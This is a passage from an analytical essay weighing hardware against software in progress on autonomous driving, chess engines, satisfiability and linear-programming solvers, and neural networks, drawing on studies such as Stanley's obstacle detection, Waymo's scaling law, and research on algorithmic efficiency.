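The Stanford team decided to "treat autonomous navigation as a software problem". Its best-documented improvement concerns the detection of false obstacles. The simplest way to find an obstacle is to divide the ground into a grid and look for two nearby laser points whose heights differ by more than some limit, such as 15 centimetres. But a vehicle on rough ground pitches and rolls, and its computer can only estimate its tilt. An error of half a degree shifts a point 30 metres away by about 26 centimetres, so flat ground can be mistaken for an obstacle. On the team's test data, the simple method marked 12.6 per cent of drivable ground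 as obstacles.

Navigation equipment accurate enough to prevent such errors cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team instead noticed that the errors followed a pattern. Two points from almost the same moment share nearly the same tilt error, which cancels when the program subtracts one height from the other. The longer the gap between the measurements, the more the error can drift. Stanley's program therefore treated the measured height difference as uncertain, with a variance that grew in proportion to the time gap, and marked an obstacle only if

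*P(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α*

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the two heights, δ is the height limit and α is the confidence threshold. The test needs little memory because the program stores only two measurements for each grid square.

The team set δ, α and the error parameters from examples. A person drove over clear ground, and the program labeled the strip under the vehicle as drivable and a strip on each side as obstacles. The side strips were often clear too, but these rough labels were good enough, and nobody had to mark pictures by hand. The tuning program then changed one parameter at a time and kept the changes that improved the result.

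Together, the new test and the tuning cut the share of drivable ground marked as obstacles from 12.6 per cent to 0.002 per cent, a factor of 6,300. The share of the side strips marked as obstacles fell only from 22.6 to 22.0 per cent, so the program had not simply become less sensitive. The simple method is a weak baseline because it ignores error altogether, but no threefold increase in computing power would have produced a change like this, and the new method needed little computation.

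### A camera that learned from the lasers

The lasers' range limited Stanley to about 25 mph. The team thought the car would need to reach 35 mph in places, so they used a camera to see further ahead. The program learned the colours of a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had found to be drivable, then looked for the same colours further away, often as far as 70 metres. When Stanley moved from tarmac to grass, the program learned the new colour in less than a second.

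Thrun and colleagues used this result only to choose a speed, since a change of colour is poor evidence of an obstacle. If the camera did not show a clear corridor for 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph. One of the three race computers did nothing but process video. They estimate that without the camera Stanley would still have finished, but about eleven minutes later, in about 7 hours 5 minutes, and possibly behind Sandstorm.

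### Why the improvement looked sudden

Stanley's team measured how far the vehicle drove, on average, before a person had to take over. That distance rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. Stanley then drove its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure. At Moravec's rate, computing power for a given price would have grown by only half over those seven months, while that distance grew about twentyfold.

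If failures strike at random, at a constant rate per mile, a vehicle that fails every 20 miles on average has about one chance in 700 of completing 132 miles, and one that fails every 200 miles has about an even chance. The race therefore made gradual progress look like a breakthrough, because its results showed little about a vehicle except whether it finished.

This kind of testing takes time as well as ideas. The team had a working prototype almost a year before the race and logged more than 1,200 miles of autonomous driving. Even so, the laser data stalled 17 times during the race, which put imaginary obstacles into the map and made Stanley swerve sharply four times. The team also left its radar unused because a faulty driver program kept stalling the computer that received the data.

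### How much did maps help?

The two leading teams differed in how much they relied on prior knowledge of the terrain. The Red Team relied on it heavily. For 2004 it collected about 650 gigabytes of maps and aerial pictures, and 14 people edited the route in the hours before the start. *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain* (Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues, 2005) describes how the team prepared detailed routes again the next year. The Stanford team gave Stanley only DARPA's list of 2,935 points and speed limits, which a laptop smoothed in about 20 seconds.

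Both approaches got a vehicle to the finish in about seven hours, so detailed maps were not essential. But DARPA's list was itself a simple map, so no vehicle had to find its own route. The list was not precise enough to follow blindly. In the narrowest mountain pass, Stanley drove an average of 66 centimetres to the right of the listed centre line, and its designers suspect that following the line would have been fatal in many places.

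Stanley also had a much easier job than a taxi. It could not drive in traffic, and DARPA's officials stopped slower vehicles so that faster ones could pass them as if they were parked. DARPA added traffic in a 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, which Carnegie Mellon won, with Stanford second. Thrun started Google's self-driving car project in 2009. Urmson later led the project, which became the robotaxi company Waymo.

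Robotaxis kept much of what had worked in the desert, including lasers, prior maps and long testing. Their developers added neural networks that learn from recorded driving, and much larger onboard computers. In 2019 Brooks put the power draw of a self-driving car's computers at 2,500 watts, five times what all of Stanley's added equipment drew. By then each watt also provided far more computation.

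### Waymo's scaling law

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how a Waymo driving model improves with greater size, more data and more training compute. The model receives the shape of the road as line segments, the state of the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users over the past five seconds, but no camera images. It predicts how up to eight of those road users will move over the next eleven seconds, one small step at a time, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text.

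The data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, more than 4,000 times the distance that Stanley had driven itself before its race. The researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, and fitted the same kind of formula that Ho and colleagues use for language models. For a given amount of training compute, C, they found the model size N and the number of training examples D that gave the lowest error:

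*N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44*

With ten times the training compute, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. But at the same training compute, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, so far more of the compute goes to processing examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that a model needs a great many examples to learn the rare cases because most driving is uneventful. They also think driving requires less stored knowledge than language.

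Because a small model runs quickly, Waymo can improve its cars by using more compute for training without increasing the compute on board by the same factor. More onboard compute also helps, because the car can generate more possible futures before it chooses one. Past a certain point, though, running a larger model is a better use of the same compute than generating more futures.

A model with lower prediction error may not drive better, because a small mistake can lead the car into situations that its training examples never covered. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore also had the models drive in 30-second simulations, among recorded road users and simulated ones that could react. They counted a run as a failure if the car collided or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, but the researchers warn that the range of compute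 they tested is too narrow to establish a law relating the two.

The error also seemed to be levelling off towards a minimum. The real unpredictability of traffic may explain some of this, but the researchers' leading explanations include too little data, overlapping training examples, and the limited description of the scene that the model receives. They tried a cheaper source of data, the recordings that Waymo's cars had made of other vehicles. Ten miles of other vehicles' driving were as useful as two to three miles of a safety driver's.

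The study is good evidence that increasing training compute and data together improves driving. It can't show the contribution of better methods, because every model had the same basic design.

### Why do the cars still drive into roadworks?

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

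Waymo also stopped driving on freeways that month. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from them on 11 November, after three entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports a separate incident in which a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The order covers only California, despite the Technopolis News headline, but Waymo voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets too, while city rides continued. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

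These failures seem to come from the software rather than a shortage of onboard compute. A car with too little compute would react late or have to slow down, and these reports contain no sign of either. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which suggests that the software handles that situation wrongly however fast it runs.

A shortage of data is a more plausible explanation. Dickmanns chose the motorway in the 1980s because it was so regular, and a car records few unusual events on such a road. But Waymo had some examples, since the 2025 study's data already included construction zones, road closures and freeways. The department noted that the incursions had continued after Waymo took corrective steps over similar incidents in May. Those steps evidently did not carry over to the closure on Route 101.

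People can usually tell that a road is closed even if they have never seen that particular arrangement of cones. If a car needs thousands of examples of closures to learn the same thing, its developers can collect more examples or find a method that learns from fewer. Whether they are short of data or of methods depends on which they could do sooner. Maps may make the problem harder, because a stored map shows a lane as open when a crew has just closed it.

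The desert accidents were easier to diagnose. Urmson and colleagues could show that Sandstorm's laser had detected the fence posts and that the planning program was at fault. An outsider would need similar records from Waymo's cars to tell whether they failed to recognise the closure on Route 101 or recognised it and drove in anyway.

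## What happens when hardware and software are tested separately?

Sensors, programs and computers for driverless vehicles all improved within a few years of one another, so the history of these vehicles can't show how much each contributed. When old software still runs, researchers can test hardware and software separately by running a modern program on an old computer and an old program on a modern one, then comparing the results. They have done this for chess and for two kinds of mathematical problem.

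### Chess at different speeds

A chess program searches through possible sequences of moves and estimates who is winning at the end of each. With ten possible moves a turn, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means evaluating a million. A computer 100 times faster can therefore search only two turns further in the same time.

Players measure strength in Elo points. Someone rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent against them, and someone rated 400 points above should score about 91 per cent.

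In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of the chess program Belle against each other that differed only in how far ahead they searched. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports that each extra level of search added about 200 points up to a rating of 2,000, and less after that. Each extra level takes about six times the computing power, so below 2,000 each doubling of computing power added nearly 80 points.

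*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a similar experiment from 2021 with Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. Stockfish played against copies of itself that could search half as many positions, and the experimenter repeated the halving twelve times. The table gives every third step.

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Points lost from the eightfold cut |
|---|---|---|
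| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 62 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 210 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 314 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 813 |

So the gain from doubling speed in chess varies. It was 14 points at the top of the range and 335 at the bottom.

Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2,860. Stockfish 8 needed to search roughly 90,000 positions per move to play that well, based on interpolation between the steps. A good home computer of 1997 could search that many per move in a tournament game, while Deep Blue searched more than 2,000 times as many every second. Other programs did not reach Kasparov's level on home computers until about 2006, so having Stockfish 8 in 1997 would have been worth about nine years of ordinary progress.

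These dates are approximate. The first version of the estimate, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, was that Stockfish 8 could match Kasparov on a 486 processor from 1994. The later version used measured Stockfish speeds instead of converting from MIPS, but for most years its figure for computing power could still be wrong by a factor of a few. Stockfish's rating also comes from games against other programs, so it may not be equivalent to a human player's.

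The opposite test, running an old program on a new computer, is harder to score. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games it played against Stockfish. That result gives only a lower limit on the difference in their ratings, which is probably more than 1,000 points by the Elo formula.

### What Deep Blue owed to its chips

Deep Blue needed so much hardware partly because its search was simple by later standards. It had 480 special-purpose chess chips (Moravec counted 256) and 30 ordinary processors. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) traces the switch from imitating human thought to raw speed to Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s. Deep Blue's engineers expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 rating points. By that rule, the same program on a machine a hundred times slower would have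 been 400 points weaker, and Kasparov would have beaten it easily.

But Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. According to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin tuned this knowledge before the second match, and three other grandmasters supplied a library of openings. The machine also used a summary of earlier grandmaster games. It is unclear how many points all this added, but Stockfish 8 shows that in 1997 the special chips substituted for software that nobody had written yet.

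### Why a statistical study gives computing power 88 per cent

Thompson, Ge and Manso reached a conclusion much closer to Moravec's in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power each program used. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, and differences in computing power explained 88 per cent of the variation in ratings.

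They also looked at four other tasks. For each tenfold increase in computing power, they found:

- Go programs gained 246 Elo points.
- Three-day weather forecasts improved by a third of a degree.
- Predictions of how proteins fold gained 6.7 points on a 100-point scale.
- BP's success rate in drilling for oil rose by 43 percentage points, though it fell by 14 points a year at constant computing power as the easy wells ran out.

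Across the five tasks, computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the variation. Thompson and colleagues emphasise that steady improvement needed exponential growth in computing power, so they expect progress to slow in many fields if computers stop getting cheaper.

This method's weakness is that it doesn't hold software fixed. If computers and search methods both improve every year, ratings will follow computing power closely even if better methods produced half the gain. The Stockfish experiment gives a rough check. Between 546,000 and 17.5 million positions per move, Stockfish 8 gained 205 points, or about 136 for each tenfold increase, which is little more than half of 242. At lower speeds it gained more than 242. Thompson and colleagues themselves mention the finding that a modern program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 home computer, which is hard to reconcile with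 leaving only 12 per cent for everything except computing power.

Grace found a case where hardware and software changed at the same time. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved some of the programs on its rating list to a much faster computer, just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the top rating jumped. Software contributed, because two other lists that had not changed their hardware then also show a large jump at about that time. Hardware contributed too, because the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points from the new computer. Nobody could have worked this out from the Swedish ratings alone. Over four decades chess programs improved by about 50 points a year, and Grace estimates, from very noisy data, that hardware was responsible for about half of that.

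### Twenty years of satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula with many true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. Engineers use such solvers to check chip designs. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 PC and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table shows the average share solved.

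| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26% | 40% |
| New solvers | 47% | 96% |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one. But both combinations solved 124 formulas if we count every formula that at least one of their solvers finished.

The combined result, in the bottom right corner of the table, matters more than software's narrow win over hardware. New hardware alone added 14 percentage points and new software alone added 21, but together they added 69, about twice the sum of the separate gains. About half the improvement therefore required both. Hardware accounts for 14 of the 69 points if it is added before the software and 49 if it is added after. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, credits hardware with 45 per cent of the total gain.

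The benefit of newer hardware varied widely around the average. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, despite twenty years of hardware progress. Siege, from 2003, solved 37 on the old computer and 93 on the new one. MapleSat19 won the 2019 solver competition but was the worst of the three new solvers on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern machines.

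The choice of old solvers also affected the result. All three recorded why a set of values had failed, to avoid repeating the mistake. Fichte and colleagues also tried two solvers from 1998 and 2000, Satz and SATO, which solved only 9 and 19 formulas on the 2019 computer. If they had used these two as the old solvers, software would have won overwhelmingly. The formulas came mostly from competitions in 2009 and 2012, which probably favours newer solvers. Every solver ran on a single processor core, so the modern computer's other cores went unused.

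### The 43-million-fold speed-up

The most famous figure in this debate is a 43-million-fold speedup in linear programming, a method for finding the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when the costs and limits are all simple sums. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers (PCAST), cites the German mathematician Martin Grötschel for this figure. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

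The factor of 43,000 appears to come from a test by Robert Bixby, a developer of the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes running three versions of CPLEX on the same 2 GHz Pentium 4, using a problem with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days to solve it, the 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds.

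Nobody seems to have run anything on a 1988 computer. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for slower processors gives the 82 years. A 1988 computer probably couldn't have held the problem in memory. In a 1999 study, the largest problem Bixby's group could fit into a PC with 512 megabytes had 1.7 million variables, only slightly more than this one.

The 43,000-fold speed-up is a real measurement, but of a single problem, which Grace thinks someone very likely chose because the speed-up was so large. Bixby's own wider study, covering roughly the same period up to 2001, credited algorithms and machines with about a thousandfold speed-up each. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that PCAST drew a conclusion about "many areas" from linear solvers alone. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the head of Gurobi,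 who had a reason to show large gains, designed and analysed the long-running solver benchmark, though it also suggests that the time limit made the result conservative.

### How a time limit changes the answer

Integer programming is the same kind of planning, except that some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send. This makes the problems much harder, because a solver may have to search through a huge tree of combinations.

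Bixby multiplied together the average gains between successive versions of CPLEX and found that the 2007 version was 29,530 times as fast as the one from 1991. Andrea Lodi compared the same two versions directly on a similar number of problems and got a factor of 68. The time limit of 30,000 seconds probably explains most of the difference. The 1991 version solved only 15 per cent of 1,852 problems within that limit. If an experimenter stops a run at the limit and records 30,000 seconds, the old program looks much faster than it was. Comparing neighbouring versions reduces this error because fewer runs hit the limit.

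Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, tried to avoid this problem. They ran the best solvers of about 2001 and of 2020 on the same modern computer and, for each problem, kept the fastest result from each generation. To measure hardware separately, they ran unchanged code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine, which was about 20 times as fast. On the problems that both generations could solve within a day, better software made solving linear programs 9 times as fast and integer programs 50 times as fast.

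Problems that only the new solvers could finish were left out of the comparison, because including them could have produced almost any speed-up. On one set of integer programs, a one-hour limit gave a speed-up of 37 and a 24-hour limit gave 335. Counting each unsolved problem as taking 100 times the 24-hour limit gave 8,125.

But most of the progress was on those problems. Of 240 integer programs in a standard collection, the old solvers could not finish 149 in a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically took under two minutes. Extra time would have helped the old solvers very little, since only 14 of all the problems in the study took them between two and 24 hours. A computer twelve times as fast would have let them solve those 14 within two hours, but hardly any others.

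This applies McCarthy's test of running a program slowly to real software. The old linear solvers mostly pass. They were slow, but given enough time and memory, they could solve nearly everything that the new ones can. The old integer solvers fail on most of the collection, and faster chips would not have changed that.

The comparison still favours the new solvers somewhat, because their developers had tuned them on these collections. It also leaves out progress since 2020, when none of the leading solvers used graphics chips. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from software and hardware for integer programs since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold, and notes that graphics chips now help with linear programs.

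### Surveys of many algorithms

Chess and solvers may be unusual, since researchers tend to measure progress in areas where it has occurred. Grace's 2013 survey covered six areas: satisfiability, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning and machine learning. In many of them, the gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. She usually had to estimate the software gain by subtracting a rough figure for hardware from the total, and some of her sources had chosen their examples to support an argument. The physics figures, for instance, come from a report arguing for more large-scale simulation.

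Sherry and Thompson avoided choosing success stories by starting from 57 textbooks. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each solving one well-defined problem exactly, and traced every improvement in the number of steps needed in the worst case. Nearly half the families had hardly improved, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, usually because a new algorithm had replaced one whose running time grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

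The results depended heavily on problem size. Algorithms had improved faster than hardware in 18 per cent of the families for problems with a thousand items, 30 per cent for a million items and 43 per cent for a billion.

Software's measured contribution depends on the size of the problem. To sort a list of n items, a simple method needs about n² steps and a better one needs about n × log₂ n. The better method reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items and about 50,000 for a million. Software's measured contribution is therefore about 500 times as large for the longer list, even though the methods themselves have not changed.

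Counting steps in the worst case also misses many practical improvements. The worst case for satisfiability is still exponential, so the count would hardly reflect most of the progress that Fichte and colleagues measured. And some theoretical improvements are useless in practice. Nobody had implemented the fastest known methods for multiplying matrices, for example, because they would be faster only on impossibly large problems.

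### Why the shares disagree

The table makes the main results as comparable as possible. For the three planning comparisons, hardware's share is the fraction of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, that came from hardware.

| Comparison | Hardware's share |
|---|---|
| One linear program, 1988 to 2003 | 39% |
| Linear programs, 2001 to 2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 58% |
| Integer programs, 2001 to 2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 43% |
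| Satisfiability, about 1999 to 2019, averaged over both orders | 45% |
| Several areas up to 2013 (Grace) | 50% to 67% |
| Chess, 1957 to 2019 (Thompson and colleagues) | 88% of the variation |

Every figure for hardware's share except the last, which comes from a correlation, is between about two fifths and two thirds. These figures agree less than they seem to, because the one for integer programs leaves out the 149 problems that only new software could solve, and the one for satisfiability would fall sharply if the baseline were slightly older solvers.

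Some methods also work well only on powerful computers. MapleSat19 is one example, and *Measuring hardware overhang* gives another from chess. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a 1990s processor, although programs of this kind can beat the older style of program on modern hardware. Stockfish's advantage over older programs also shrinks on very slow computers, which can't search enough positions for clever methods to help much. An experiment on old hardware therefore understates the benefit of software written for new hardware.

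Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithms for integer programming no longer reinforce each other as well as they once did. Recent computers offer more cores rather than much faster ones, and extra cores help mainly when there is a large search tree to divide up. But modern solvers avoid searching the tree where they can, and they solved 25 problems without branching, compared with two for the old solvers.

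### How much of this applies to a robot's eyes?

Chess, satisfiability and planning have exact rules, and each has had a correct but slow method for decades, so better software mostly means getting the same answer sooner. In perception, as McCarthy pointed out, there was usually no correct program to speed up, so a measured speed-up would leave out the most important part of software's contribution.

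None of these solvers learns from recorded examples either, so the experiments don't measure the effect of data. Robots also have much tighter deadlines. Fifteen minutes per formula would be far too long for a car, and a program that has a tenth of a second falls at the slow end of the Stockfish table, where each doubling of speed helps most.

Grace included some perception in her survey, but she could not separate the inputs to progress in that field. She quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, on the 2012 image-recognition contest, in which one team got 15 per cent of its answers wrong and everyone else about 25 per cent. LeCun said the winners had used his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He credited their success to a very efficient program for graphics chips, a large set of pictures, and eight months of experimenting.

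## How much of the progress in neural networks came from computing power?

The network behind that 2012 result was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. Within a year or two, most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks. People who credit hardware, methods or data for progress in AI all cite AlexNet as an example.

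### Three explanations for AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The ImageNet contest counted a program as wrong if its five best guesses did not include the correct category. A single AlexNet got 18.2 per cent wrong. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks and got 15.3 per cent wrong, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. So about a quarter of the winning margin came from training extra networks, two of them on a larger set of pictures.

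AlexNet's basic method, training a multilayer network with back-propagation, had been in use since the 1980s, but some parts were new. Each unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A small test network trained six times as fast with this rule as with the usual smooth response. AlexNet also used dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step to stop the network from memorising its training pictures.

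Training AlexNet took about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations, according to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a page of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. Two NVIDIA graphics chips did the work in five to six days. An ordinary processor of the time would have needed well over a month, which would have been tolerable for one run but not for the many runs it takes to get a design right. If the network had also used the older type of unit, each run might have taken more than half a year. Stanford's KL-10 would have needed about 14,000 years, so AlexNet, unlike ALVINN, was far beyond the computers of 1979.

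Until shortly before AlexNet, most sets of labelled pictures contained only tens of thousands of examples. ImageNet, the collection AlexNet learned from, had more than 15 million. In notes for a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient", but they also write that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

The dates also don't show how much of the progress came from computing power. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, NVIDIA announced CUDA, which lets its graphics chips do other kinds of work, in 2006, and the ImageNet dataset followed in 2009. The data came after the computing platform, but AlexNet didn't appear for another three years, and in that time graphics chips got faster and researchers developed dropout.

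### How much compute did later networks save?

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured the contribution of methods developed after AlexNet. They retrained well-known later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet. It made one twenty-second as many passes through the training images, and each pass took half the arithmetic. The compute required had halved every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, if it means a doubling every two years, would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

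The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. The figure also leaves out the progress that made AlexNet's accuracy possible. Hernandez and Brown thought such advances might be worth a factor of 100 or more.

They also combined their result with the growth of the largest training runs, which used 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012. Methods had become 25 times as efficient by then, so effective compute had grown by a factor of 7.5 million. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 80 per cent of that growth.

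Most of the 80 per cent came from spending more money and running more chips in parallel, rather than from faster chips. Moore's law would have supplied a factor of 8 over six years, leaving a factor of 37,500 to the extra spending and parallel use. That puts the shares of progress at about 13 per cent for better chips, 67 per cent for using more of them and 20 per cent for methods. Moravec had expected progress to follow the falling price of computing. The growth after 2012 looks more like Hanson's proposal to spend the research budget on supercomputers, although the researchers kept their jobs.

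In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used the published results of image-recognition models instead of retraining the models. They fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from training compute, the number of pictures and the year, and attributed the effect of the year to better methods. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

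They found that the share due to methods fell over time. Between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a later network, methods accounted for 71 per cent of the improvement and compute for 29 per cent. Between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, a newer and much larger model, methods accounted for 25 per cent, compute for 50 per cent and extra pictures for 25 per cent.

Erdil and Besiroglu also explain why their rate is faster than the 2020 one. AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which older networks can reach with moderate extra compute. On a harder target, an old network might need an almost unlimited amount, so nearly all the progress is attributed to better methods. Erdil and Besiroglu tried several targets and found a halving time of nearly eight months for 60 per cent accuracy and about three weeks for 88 per cent. The same effect appeared with the integer programs that old solvers could not finish in a day.

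### Computing a share for language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and an older standard collection of text. The compute needed to reach a given level of error halved about every eight months. They calculate that between 2014 and 2023, better software was worth as much as 22,000 times more training compute, while training compute itself grew about a million-fold.

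To turn these figures into shares, take the logarithm of each:

*software: log₁₀ 22,000 = 4.3*

*training compute: log₁₀ 1,000,000 = 6.0*

*compute's share: 6.0 ÷ (6.0 + 4.3) = 58 per cent*

Gundlach and colleagues, discussing the same study, put the growth in compute at seven orders of magnitude instead of six. That makes compute's share 62 per cent, closer to the "slightly under two-thirds" that Ho and colleagues give.

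The uncertainty in the halving time matters more. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. With a halving time of 14.3 months, software improves about 190-fold over nine years and compute's share of the progress is 73 per cent. With 4.5 months, software improves about 17 million-fold and compute's share is 45 per cent, so the study doesn't rule out that software contributed more than half.

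Ho and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000 figure. Their data don't directly show a gain that large, and models got bigger as methods improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. They also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in prediction itself, and attributed 60 to 95 per cent to scaling, which includes training on more text, and 5 to 40 per cent to better software.

### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

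Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the improvements that made up the 22,000-fold gain. Much of their study compares two types of network, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and Transformers. Many leading language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which read text one piece at a time and update a running summary as they go. Nearly all large language models now use Transformers, which researchers introduced in 2017. A Transformer can look back directly at all the earlier pieces of text and learns which of them matter for predicting the next one.

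In one study, researchers started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version (a procedure called ablation), and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error. Most changes made little difference. The largest effect came from rescaling the numbers after each layer instead of before it, which required 1.87 times as much compute. An older way of representing word order required 1.44 times as much, and an older type of unit 1.17 times. Changing the schedule for lowering the learning rate made a difference of less than a factor of 1.05.

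Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the researchers found that the complete modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each part has improved.

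They then included published estimates for improvements they could not test. These were a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, about 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting up text. The combined factor was about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Why the Transformer gains more at larger scale

Their explanation is that some improvements are worth more in larger training runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each type:

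*L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)*

L is the error, 1.9 is the part of it that no model can remove, C is the training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α determines how fast the error falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, the Transformer's advantage more than doubles each time its training compute grows tenfold. Later refinements to the Transformer hardly changed the exponent, since a version with parts from about 2017 had one of 0.089.

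The improvement from switching from LSTMs to Transformers therefore depends on scale. It was 7.9-fold, including the later refinements, at the error level of the small ablation tests, and 29-fold at a lower error.

The other scale-dependent improvement was in how developers divided their compute between larger models and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, to about 3.2 times their previous size. Kaplan's group erred partly because its experiments were small. The error wasted little compute at first, but more as models grew.

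Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total, but 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total. The researchers suggest that better data, many small untested improvements or an error in the slopes could explain the gap.

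These results also make compute's share of the progress depend on whether we credit compute or methods first. At about 10¹⁶ operations, a millionth of the 2023 figure, all the improvements in methods together gave only about a 20-fold gain. If we credit the millionfold growth in compute first, it accounts for 63 per cent of the total logarithmic gain. If we credit the methods first, they account for only the factor of 20, and compute's share rises to 86 per cent. The average of the two shares is about three quarters. A laboratory limited to 10¹⁶ operations would have gained less from methods than from ten years of Moore's law, which provides a factor of 32.

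### A growth rate of 63 per cent or zero

Suppose developers had kept training the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer since its invention, increasing only the compute each year. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, Gundlach and colleagues calculate, the model's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year. After five years, the gain would be more than eleven times as large without any improvement in methods.

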